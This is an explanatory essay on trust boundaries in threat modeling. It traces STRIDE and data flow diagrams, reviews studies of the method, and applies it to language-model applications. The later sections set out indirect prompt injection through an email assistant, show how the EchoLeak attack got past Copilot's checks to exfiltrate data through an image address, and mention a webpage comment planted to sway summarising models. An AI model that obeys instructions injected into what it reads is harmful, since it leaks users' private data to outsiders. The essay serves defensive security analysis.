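# Trust boundaries in threat modeling and their use for language-model systems

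## What is a trust boundary, and where did the idea come from?

In software security, a trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. For example, when a visitor fills in an order form on a shop's website, the browser sends it to the shop's web server. The shop's engineers control what runs on the server but not what runs in the browser. The web page may limit the quantity to two digits and keep the price in a hidden field, but a visitor can bypass the page and send the server any text, including a price of one cent. The engineers therefore trust their server program more than the data it receives, and the trust boundary lies between the browser and the server. The server program has to look up the price itself and check every field, even those the browser has already checked.

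Engineers draw trust boundaries as lines on a diagram during threat modeling, a structured review of a system's design to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The lines help them decide where to look for attacks and where to put checks. The practice developed around operating systems and web applications. Engineers now also apply it to programs built on language models, where instructions and untrusted text arrive through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them.

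### The diagram and the six threats

Threat modellers usually draw a data flow diagram (DFD), which has four kinds of element. An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is a person or system outside the modeller's control. A process, drawn as a circle, is running code. A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, is a place where data is kept, such as a file or a database. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, is data moving between the other elements. In the shop's diagram, the visitor's browser is an external entity, the server program is a process, the order database is a data store, and the submitted form is a data flow. The trust boundary is a dotted line across the arrow from browser to server.

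Once they have the diagram, the engineers need some idea of what to look for. In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft engineers point out that everyone wants a system with integrity and availability, but no programmer can call a ready-made function that supplies them. They work from the threats instead. STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and they pair each kind with the security property it violates. The table applies these pairs to the order form.

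| Threat | In the shop | Property violated |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in as a customer | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone alters an order on its way to the server | Integrity |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no record to prove it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | One customer reads another's address | Confidentiality |
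| Denial of service | A flood of forms stops the shop from taking orders | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | A visitor gets text from the form to run as code on the server | Authorization |

### How the line got onto the diagram

Data flow diagrams are older than threat modeling. Software analysts took them up in the 1970s as part of structured analysis, a way of describing what a business system does with its information before anyone writes the program. Their diagrams had no symbol for trust, so an order from a stranger and a record from the firm's own ledger were both drawn as arrows.

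STRIDE came from Microsoft, where Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, urged every product team to use the six categories during design. The memo appeared in an internal journal on April 1, 1999, and Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the public had no access to it for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg sorted the threats by type of product, without using data flow diagrams or trust boundaries. For example, they held that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, which rely on the operating system to distinguish privileged users from others. But the memo does include the idea behind trust boundaries. Kohnfelder and Garg list "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process" among the ways of gaining privilege, and they warn product teams against trusting client systems.

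The term "trust boundary" arrived between the first and second editions of *Writing Secure Code*, by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modeling within Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (the security steps the company requires in building its products), went back through the early books for the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* The first edition does not mention trust boundaries, and its sample threat models have none. The second edition defines the term on page 345 and includes an example with shading to mark the boundary and its "chokepoint".

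Shostack dates the two editions to 2002 and 2003 in the blog post, but to 2001 and 2002 in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a 2008 workshop paper. Both pairs of dates have a basis. The first edition of LeBlanc and Howard's *Writing Secure Code* (2001) went on sale on November 3, 2001, but libraries catalogue it by its imprint year, as Howard and LeBlanc (2002). The second edition is catalogued as Howard and LeBlanc (2003) but came out in December 2002, so the definition reached readers at the very end of that year. In January 2002, Bill Gates had called on Microsoft's staff to make "Trustworthy Computing" a priority, and according to Microsoft's *Programming Secure Systems in an Insecure World* (2002), the company was using the book to help train thousands of developers, testers and designers. They were using the first edition, which did not include trust boundaries.

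Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder came close to the modern drawing in their book *Threat Modeling* (2004). They wrote at length about "trust levels", compared a system to a building with walls, and used a dashed line for a "privilege boundary", which separates processing nodes with different trust levels. By 2006, Hernan and colleagues were adding the trust boundary, drawn as a dotted line, to the four standard symbols of data flow diagrams. Shostack says Microsoft had settled on these diagrams because they are easy to understand and because they follow the data, as many attacks do. Shostack is fairly sure of having inherited the phrase "trust boundary" without giving it much thought, and reports that some people in training sessions find it mystifying.

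### Three definitions

Some of the confusion about trust boundaries comes from conflicting definitions. Hernan and colleagues define them as "the border between trusted and untrusted elements". This definition works for the order form, but less well once the shop adds a payment system. The engineers may trust their web server more than the visitor but less than the payment system, which puts the server on both sides of the border. Hernan and colleagues seem to have noticed this difficulty, since they call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective of the symbols and observe that people who trust a dentist with their teeth probably would not let the dentist change their spark plugs. If trust depends on the task, one line cannot divide the trusted from the untrusted for every purpose.

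In the 2008 paper, Shostack defines trust boundaries as places where the two sides "operate at different privilege levels". An engineer can check for this difference by looking up which account each program runs under and what that account may do. Taken literally, though, the definition would put no boundary between two customers of the same shop, who have identical privileges but must not read each other's orders.

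The third definition, of a "security boundary", comes from Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, a public statement of which flaws in Windows the company means to fix. Microsoft describes a security boundary as a "logical separation" between the code and data of domains with "different levels of trust". Levels allow for more than two degrees of trust, so this definition covers the payment system. It fits the two customers less well. Microsoft lists a security boundary between any user and any other, although neither ranks above the other, so their levels differ only from each user's own point of view. Microsoft is also defining a different kind of thing, because a separation has to exist in the running software, whereas a border or a place can be drawn on a diagram even if nothing in the system enforces it.

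### Trust boundaries and security boundaries

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation that it undertakes to defend. When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, the company intends to issue an update or guidance where that is "commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for a later version. Microsoft names ten security boundaries for Windows, and nothing else counts as one unless the company explicitly says so.

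The list includes the separation between kernel mode and user mode. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the whole machine, while ordinary programs run in user mode. Microsoft's stated goal is to prevent user-mode programs without administrator rights from reaching or tampering with the kernel's code and data.

The step from administrator to kernel is not a security boundary, and Microsoft has said so in the criteria since January 2019. An administrator can already disable security features and uninstall security updates, so a wall at that point would protect very little. (The exclusion covers only the ordinary Windows kernel, the NT kernel. It does not extend to the separate Secure Kernel.)

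User Account Control (UAC) is the prompt that asks for consent before a program makes changes to the whole system. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, a measure that adds some protection but may have limits built into its design. Microsoft does not plan to fix UAC bypasses by default, and it pays no bounty for them. But the program that triggers the prompt has fewer privileges before it than after, so by Shostack's 2008 definition the prompt marks a trust boundary.

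The classification affects which flaws Microsoft fixes. According to *Windows Administrator Protection*, a post from Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, Microsoft stopped prioritizing fixes for UAC bypasses after it downgraded UAC from a boundary to a feature. A public tool now lists 81 bypass techniques, some of which Microsoft has since blocked, and malware regularly uses known ones. The post's author had known of another possible bypass for years and saw no point in reporting it.

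Microsoft then built a stricter replacement, Administrator protection, which uses a hidden, separate account for each user's administrative work. By December 2024, Microsoft was promising that the feature "introduces a new security boundary" and that it would fix any reported security bugs. However, in *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), the notes to the update that began the current rollout, Microsoft states that it does not classify the feature as a formal security boundary and leaves it off by default. Microsoft's documentation page of the same date, *Administrator protection* (2026), still describes the hidden accounts and separate profiles but no longer includes the clause about their making elevation a security boundary.

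Shostack objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a vendor commits to defending it. The blog post quotes the security engineer Crispin Cowan, who wrote that "security boundary" at Microsoft had in practice come to mean a trust boundary that the company had robustly defended over a long period. Shostack would rather have a company commit to every trust boundary it defines and publicly abandon any that turns out to be no good. Shostack's example is UAC. Shostack says Microsoft gave it up as a boundary before it shipped, after an internal team had shown that nobody could defend it, though it still did some good by getting applications to stop running as administrator. Shostack suspects that companies avoid such announcements because they invite questions about how well the company designed and defended the boundary.

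The objection seems right for threat modeling. An attacker who gets from a limited account to an administrator's gains the same power whatever Microsoft calls the step, and an engineer who draws boundaries only where a vendor has promised to defend them will overlook it. The Windows list is useful later, for checking whether anything will enforce a boundary the engineer has drawn. Shostack also passes on a point from the privacy researcher Kim Wuyts in favour of the older word, which is that "trust" includes privacy and "security" tends to leave it out.

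### The trusted computing base and the confused deputy

Microsoft leaves administrators out because they belong to the trusted computing base of Windows. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" here means only that everything else depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. In the shop, the base includes the server's operating system, the order program, the database software and the people with administrator passwords, but not the browser. Kohnfelder and Garg had already conceded in 1999 that if an administrator turns rogue "there is very little we can do". Each part added to the base is another whose failure can compromise the rest of the system, which is a good reason to keep the base small.

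A program can also cause damage while working as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a SYSX file, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

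Only a file name crossed the trust boundary between the user and the compiler, and a check on the name's form would have found nothing wrong. The operating system checked the compiler's authority, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

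Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but some user might have a legitimate reason to send output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

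Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file. The user would give it another for the debugging output, instead of a file name, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the compiler to write there.

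## How do trust boundaries help find threats, and how well does the method work?

Hernan and colleagues use the sales database of a fictional company, Fabrikam, to show how engineers work with trust boundaries. The company wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople's computers, analyse them on a central server and produce weekly reports.

### The Fabrikam sales database

The first diagram covers both sides of the system, the salespeople's and the server's. Each salesperson's side has the salesperson, an accounting application, the accounting data and a program that sends the files. The server's side has one process that collects the files and another that analyses them. Its two data stores are a list of the sales force's systems and an analysis database. The three data flows to examine are the sales files and the list, which both go to the collection process, and the results,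 which go from the analysis process to the database. One trust boundary separates the two sides, and only the sales files cross it.

Hernan and colleagues find two faults in this diagram. First, it shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it. Fabrikam had not mentioned any readers because they had no bearing on the problem it described, but anyone who can read the database can also leak it, so the diagram needs a reader. Second, it shows both sides of the boundary in detail at once. Drawing the sending program tempts the engineers to assume that all files will come from it, when an attacker can write a different program and send anything.

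The redrawn diagram merges collection and analysis into one process, since both are inside the same boundary, and shows the salespeople's side only as external entities. The engineers now make no assumptions about what the salespeople's computers will do. This threat model covers only the server, so to complete it the engineers would draw a second diagram from the salespeople's side, with the server as an external entity.

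The engineers then look up which STRIDE threats to consider for each kind of element.

| Element | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

The table lists three threats to the sales files as they cross the boundary. Someone could alter a file on its way over the Internet, read it, or stop salespeople from reaching the server. Blocking access would do the most harm on the last day of a quarter. Spoofing and repudiation are threats at the two ends of the flow. Another company could pose as Fabrikam's server and collect the sales figures, or a salesperson could overwrite an earlier submission and deny it.

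An engineer cannot know exactly what to check from a word like "tampering", so Hernan and colleagues use threat trees, which break each kind of threat into specific questions. The first question about tampering with a data flow is whether it has a defence against replay, such as time stamps or counters. By asking it, they find an attack they had missed, in which a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii sends the same valid file twice. The engineers might find that each file already has an effectively random identifier, and Fabrikam would then have to decide whether that is enough protection.

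The table has no row for trust boundaries. Hernan and colleagues mention "unique threats that affect your trust boundaries" but do not list any. In their example, the boundary helps the engineers decide what to treat as an external entity and how much time to spend on each flow.

Hernan and colleagues imagine a theorist and a practitioner arguing about the flow from the analysis process to the database, which stays on the server's side of the trust boundary. The theorist would ignore this flow because the engineers trust everything inside the boundary, and the practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both. They conclude that the sales files deserve more effort because they are more exposed, but that the internal flow still carries some risk. Part of that risk is that the diagram may be wrong. It seems to put the database on the same machine as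 the analysis process, and perhaps nobody has decided that yet. If the database ends up on a remote machine, the internal flow will probably be about as exposed as the sales files.

Some evidence from industry supports setting priorities early. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared a technique that considers risk first with one that considers it last. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner.

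### Elements and interactions

Threat modellers call this method STRIDE per element because they examine each element of the diagram in turn. In STRIDE per interaction, they consider a sender, a receiver and the data flow between them together. At Fabrikam, they would ask what could go wrong when a salesperson sends a file to the collection process, and would probably notice at once that nobody has said how the server will know which salesperson sent it. Working per element, they might notice this only when they reached the salesperson.

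Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet show that a system built from spoofing-resistant parts will itself resist spoofing, which is a reason to examine how the parts interact. Threats often appear only when engineers connect systems, for example when they connect a system to the Internet even though its designers never intended that.

The trust boundary matters more in STRIDE per interaction, since the interactions that cross it are the obvious place to start. An engineer short of time could review only those. This would save a lot of work, but if the boundary were misplaced, the engineer would miss threats that a review of every element would have caught, such as those to Fabrikam's internal database flow.

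Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, tested which approach works better. The earlier experiment had 110 students, and they repeated it with 45 master's students, who worked in 22 teams on a home monitoring system. STRIDE per interaction has a reputation as the version for experts, because its table of threats is larger and, according to its documentation, "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". In the results below, precision is the share of reported threats that were correct.

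| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

STRIDE per element did slightly better in the original experiment and slightly worse in the replication, but neither showed a significant difference in precision or productivity. Mbaka and Tuma could not show that the two approaches were equivalent either. Their sample was small, and one team produced 63 of the 135 incorrect threats in the per-element group. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, the share of existing threats that a team finds, but the replication did not measure recall.

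### Is the dotted line too vague?

In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue that data flow diagrams leave out too much of what a security review needs. They complain, for example, that people use the dotted line marking a trust boundary for at least three things: a change in trust or privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, and the physical or network location of the parts.

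Their example is a hospital information system that copies patients' records to a cloud service. Dotted lines surround the hospital, the cloud service, and the storage inside the cloud service. The first two lines show where the software runs, and the third marks a different privilege level. The line around the cloud service may also mean that the attacker is outside it, but the line around the hospital may not, because an attacker could be on the premises. An engineer who misreads a line may put an access check where it is ineffective.

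Sion and colleagues also object that the diagram does not distinguish data that a program will treat as data from data that it will treat as code. In the hospital diagram, one arrow carries health data and another carries a query in SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Both are plain arrows with labels. But if a program builds the query from text that an outsider typed, the outsider may be able to add commands of their own, an attack called SQL injection. (Language models make the distinction harder still, since they may treat any text they read as an instruction.)

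This second complaint seems more serious. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, analysed 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which something crossed a trust boundary, passed a check that worked as designed, and still did harm. In 59 of them, what crossed the boundary caused unintended behaviour on the receiving side, for example because data ran as code. In the Log4Shell attacks, text that was valid as a log entry made the logging program contact an attacker's server. Kim and colleagues left out incidents where the check was missing or broken, so their figures do not measure how common such failures are among all attacks.

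They propose that engineers, after choosing a defence, also ask what a successful check would leave unproved. For example, the SolarWinds attackers altered the company's software before it was signed, and about 18,000 organisations installed updates with a genuine signature. The signature proved who had signed the update and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the company had built it from the intended source code.

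Adam Shostack answered the critics in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recommends the paper but objects to the question in its subtitle, whether data flow diagrams are "enough", because different organisations need different things. He also adds a fourth meaning, that a trust boundary indicates some control separating principals, the people or programs whose identities affect what a system allows. Under this definition, unlike his 2008 one, there is a boundary between two customers of the same shop, because a control keeps their orders separate.

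The fourth meaning is useful because engineers can write beside each line whom it separates and how. If they cannot name a control, either a defence is missing or the line only shows where the machines are. Taken literally, though, this meaning implies that a place with no control has no boundary, yet those are the places a threat modeller most needs to mark. It also doesn't address the difference between data and code.

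Part of the confusion comes from how trust boundaries are drawn. People have asked Shostack whether a given process is inside an arc. *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, instead uses a labeled closed shape, usually a box, for the trust boundary. The label could identify the box as a network, a privilege level or an assumption about the attacker.

The best argument for leaving the notation unchanged is that people use it because it is simple. Sion and colleagues accept that simplicity is a strength, because participants need to learn only a few symbols and no software engineering. They expect a richer notation to be harder to adopt, and doubt that one notation will suit every project. Sion, Scandariato and Shostack then worked together on a compromise, *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020). They traced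 untrusted data through a design by combining an ordinary data flow diagram with separate models of users and requirements, adding nothing to the diagram. An interview study published by the Dutch cyber security centre, NCSC (2025), also found that organisations prefer pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes.

Most teams should probably keep the symbols and write more on them. For example, the label "SQL query, includes text typed by the physician" fits on an arrow and gives a reviewer a warning that a plain arrow lacks. Sion and colleagues would reply that such notes are easy to forget or misread, which is a fair objection for a large system that many people maintain.

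### How many threats does STRIDE find?

Hernan and colleagues reported in 2006 that the method had found a design problem in nearly every case at Microsoft, but they gave no figures. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first measurements in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). Over three years, they had 57 master's students apply STRIDE per element to a newspaper publisher's online system. In the first two years, 41 of the students worked in ten teams.

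On average, those ten teams found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. Precision was 0.81 and recall only 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time they spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and their precision (0.76) and recall (0.31) were similar. The students did not find the method hard, and they did not seem to realise how much they were missing.

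Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against Microsoft's threat trees, a catalogue of threats, so a recall of 0.36 means that the students covered about a third of the relevant entries. The entries they missed were not necessarily exploitable. One team did much better, finding 53 threats and overlooking only two, but it also reported the most incorrect threats.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the students would have found fewer threats without STRIDE. The third-year teams' work is weak evidence that STRIDE helped. Before using it, they had assumed that some way of checking users' identities was in place. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real server. But there were only four teams, and by then they had also spent longer thinking about the system.

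In a more recent test that doesn't rely on a catalogue, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications whose developers had deliberately built in a total of 70 vulnerabilities. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool and to their own tool, which uses the language model GPT-5. An expert then judged which vulnerabilities were covered by the threats each tool listed. Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70, and the GPT-5 tool covered 65.

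The margin is partly due to the set-up. The figure of 65 combines two runs on the larger application, for which the language model also received extra documentation. Without that documentation, it was still well ahead, covering 53 of the 70. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support feature. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a tool could have scored well by producing a very long list.

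### Does the diagram help?

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues gave 24 master's students the source code and a written description of an application, along with six tasks, such as finding out whether certain connections were encrypted. Each student worked on one application with a data flow diagram and on a similar one without, a week apart. They averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, an improvement of 41 per cent (p = 0.0025), and using the diagram took almost no extra time.

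These diagrams were unusually informative, with notes on security features and links to the relevant code, so they contained some of the answers. The tasks also tested whether students understood the system, not whether they could think of attacks on it. When students had to point to code that supported their answers, they did no better with the diagram (2.71 against 3.08, not a significant difference).

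The results were less encouraging when students had to judge threats that someone else had listed. In a pilot by Mbaka and Tuma (2024), *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, 41 master's students each saw ten realistic threats and ten bogus ones and had to pick out the realistic ones. Students had a diagram, help from ChatGPT, both or neither.

| Available to the student | Realistic threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
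|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the diagram made no major difference. If anything, the students with diagrams did worse at recognising realistic threats, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The pilot was small, and they designed the main experiment for practitioners. The students may also have had little need for a diagram, because each threat came with a description and a list of the parts it affected.

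None of these experiments isolates the effect of the trust boundary. Schneider and colleagues compared a richly annotated diagram with no diagram. Scandariato and colleagues counted the processes, data stores, external entities and data flows in their students' diagrams, but not the boundaries. The two STRIDE variants differ in how people go through a diagram, not in whether it has boundaries. A direct test would compare the threats found by two groups using the same diagram, with the trust boundaries removed from one group's copy.

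### Checking the diagram against the code

Even a careful analysis can go wrong if the diagram does not match the software. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (2006) describes a tool that Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr built at Microsoft, where one large project already had more than 1,400 such diagrams. The tool finds which parts of the compiled program call each other, draws a diagram of those calls, and compares it with the engineers' diagram. It reports flows that appear in both, only in the code, or only in the engineers' diagram.

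The engineers' diagram for Minesweeper, a small game that came with Windows, omitted two entry points: the Windows registry, which stores settings, and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls. In a larger system, the threat model referred to program files that no longer existed. The tool also found an unexpected flow in that system, leading to a function documented as not recommended because of security loopholes. The developers agreed to act on this finding.

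The comparison still takes human effort. For one part of an operating system, the first attempts produced 11 matches and 74 mismatches. After an hour's meeting with the developer and some emails, Abi-Antoun and colleagues could account for all the mismatches, mostly by regrouping functions and correcting the diagram. In *Checking Security Compliance between Models and Code* (2021), the developer also helps an algorithm match the code to the diagram. If the code then sends a critical asset along a flow that the diagram lacks, the paper counts this as a security violation.

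The Microsoft tool cannot check the trust boundaries. It cannot infer them from the code, so it copies them from the engineers' diagram. If the engineers drew a boundary where the software enforces nothing, that boundary will appear in both diagrams, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

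## Where are the trust boundaries in a language-model application?

Engineers have to decide where a trust boundary belongs. In most software, they can start from the machines, accounts and networks involved. A language model makes this harder because it takes text from the developer, the user and strangers as a single input.

### One sequence of text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The application around the model assembles the text the model reads before it answers, which is called the context window. The application usually starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and adds the conversation so far and any documents it has looked up.

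The model only produces text, so other software has to act for it. In a tool call, the model writes a tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message, and the surrounding software carries out the action. The software then adds the result to the context window, and the model may make another call. An agent is a model that runs in this loop on a user's behalf.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to exceed its discount limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a CV. Shostack (2026) gives a harmless example in *PHANTOM-B*, a threat list for people who build on language models. A page on Shostack's own website contains a comment asking any model that summarises the page to praise Shostack's training courses.

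### Why a prompt is not like a database query

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent reliably with parameterised queries. Suppose a visitor types SQL commands into a form that asks for a surname. The program sends the database its own command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so it searches for a customer with that text as a surname and doesn't run the visitor's commands.

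A prompt has no placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between the two and only ever predicts the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

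Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to prioritize the system prompt when instructions conflict. But this is only a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested whether models would keep secrets contained in their system prompts, and most did not. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tries to build separation by origin into the model itself.

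Recognising instructions would not be enough anyway. Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve the odd out-of-policy expense than to lose her employees' loyalty. The story gives no order, yet Shostack expects a 2026 model with no other controls to approve the claim. An application puts a document in the context window so that it will influence the answer, whereas a surname cannot change what a database query means.

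### An email assistant

Consider an assistant that answers questions about a user's email and can send replies. Its diagram has six numbered flows.

1. **Outsider to mailbox.** Anyone who knows the address can send an email.
2. **User to application.** The user asks for something, such as a summary of the week's mail.
3. **Mailbox to prompt.** The application finds relevant emails and copies them into the prompt.
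4. **Prompt to model.** The application sends the model the whole prompt, including the system prompt and the user's question.
5. **Model to send-mail tool.** The model asks the tool to send a message.
6. **Model to display.** The answer appears on the user's screen.

Shostack holds that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models, and the ordinary symbols cover everything here. The hard part is deciding where to draw the trust boundaries.

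Suppose a company runs the mailbox and the application on its own servers and rents the model from a provider. If boundaries follow machines and networks, flow 1 crosses one when the email arrives from the Internet. Flow 2 crosses one between the user's laptop and the server, and flow 4 crosses one on the way to the provider. Flow 3 crosses no boundary, because one of the company's programs reads the company's own data store.

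Flow 3 does cross a trust boundary if boundaries follow provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of data and what it has passed through. It moves a stranger's words from a store, where they have no effect, and puts them next to the developer's instructions. It is also the last point at which the application can handle each email separately, with its recorded sender. After flow 4, the model has a single sequence of text.

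The choice affects what a review covers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries. It treats flows across the boundaries as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure "due to mutual trust". If the mailbox and the application were inside the same boundary, that assumption would exempt flow 3 from the review.

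STRIDE per element would also cover flow 3 incompletely. For a data flow, it lists only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an engineer might dismiss tampering because the email reached the prompt exactly as the sender wrote it. Spoofing and elevation of privilege describe the attack better. STRIDE per interaction includes both, and the table below applies it to this flow and to the model's two outputs.

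| Threat | Mailbox to prompt (3) | Model to send-mail tool (5) | Model to display (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An email poses as an instruction from the user or developer | A contact receives an outsider's message under the user's name | The answer imitates a warning from the user's employer |
| Tampering | An email changes the model's task | The model changes the recipient or wording of a reply | The summary misstates an email |
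| Repudiation | The log does not show which email changed the task | The user denies sending a message, and the log shows only that the assistant sent it | Nobody can trace a false statement to the email behind it |
| Information disclosure | Private emails enter the same prompt as the outsider's | A message carries private mail to the outsider | The answer includes a web address containing private data, and the display contacts it |
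| Denial of service | A very long email leaves no room for others | The assistant sends so much mail that the provider blocks the account | The answer is useless |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone who could only send mail now directs the assistant | The outsider benefits from the user's permission to send | Text in the answer runs as code in the user's browser |

The last entry for the send-mail tool is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Hardy's remedy, the capability, ties every write to a known authority, but a model's request to send a message does not show whether it came from the user's question or a stranger's email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

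### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

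The attack follows the email assistant's diagram closely. Someone with no account at the company emails an employee (flow 1). The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential (flow 2). Copilot retrieves the outsider's email along with internal material and puts both in the prompt (flows 3 and 4). The model's answer then includes an image address that contains confidential data (flow 6). The employee's software requests the image without the employee clicking on anything, and a Microsoft service passes the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

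The diagram above has no arrow for that last step. An engineer who assumed that the data flow ended at the display would miss it, and so would one who worried only about tools, since Copilot could not send email on its own.

Microsoft had put checks at several of the crossings. One looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another removed external links from answers, and a third limited which sites the user's software could contact. The attack got past all three. None of them controlled whether a stranger's email could influence an answer drawn from confidential files. The researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, stressed that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

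Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, and in saying that such attacks had been largely theoretical. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which stole data when the user clicked a link. He also explains the danger more generally, as arising whenever one system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

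Windows Central's *A critical Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* reports on SearchLeak, a similar but later flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. Varonis Threat Labs found the flaw, which used "parameter-to-prompt injection". As the name suggests, the attacker's text arrived as a parameter of a request, so in the email assistant it would come in through flow 2. Text that seems to come from the user may therefore have been written by someone else.

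### Five boundaries inside an agent

The email assistant has one tool, but an agent on someone's own computer may be able to use the command line, files, browser and stored passwords. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of one such agent, OpenClaw. They focused on its runtime, the ordinary code that builds prompts, interprets the model's output, starts tools and checks permissions.

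They began with a data flow diagram and three boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools, and where the agent accesses the network. At each one they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. They left out repudiation because they treated it as a logging matter, and most denial of service because a source code audit cannot reveal it. They split tampering in two because checking text that enters the prompt doesn't protect a tool from bad arguments. This gave them five boundaries, each with a question the runtime must resolve.

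| What crosses the boundary | Question | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt or the agent's memory | Is it safe to place among trusted instructions? | Tampering |
| An argument on its way to a command or add-on | Is it safe to execute? | Tampering |
| An action on the computer's files or other resources | Does it stay within its permitted area and size? | Elevation of privilege |
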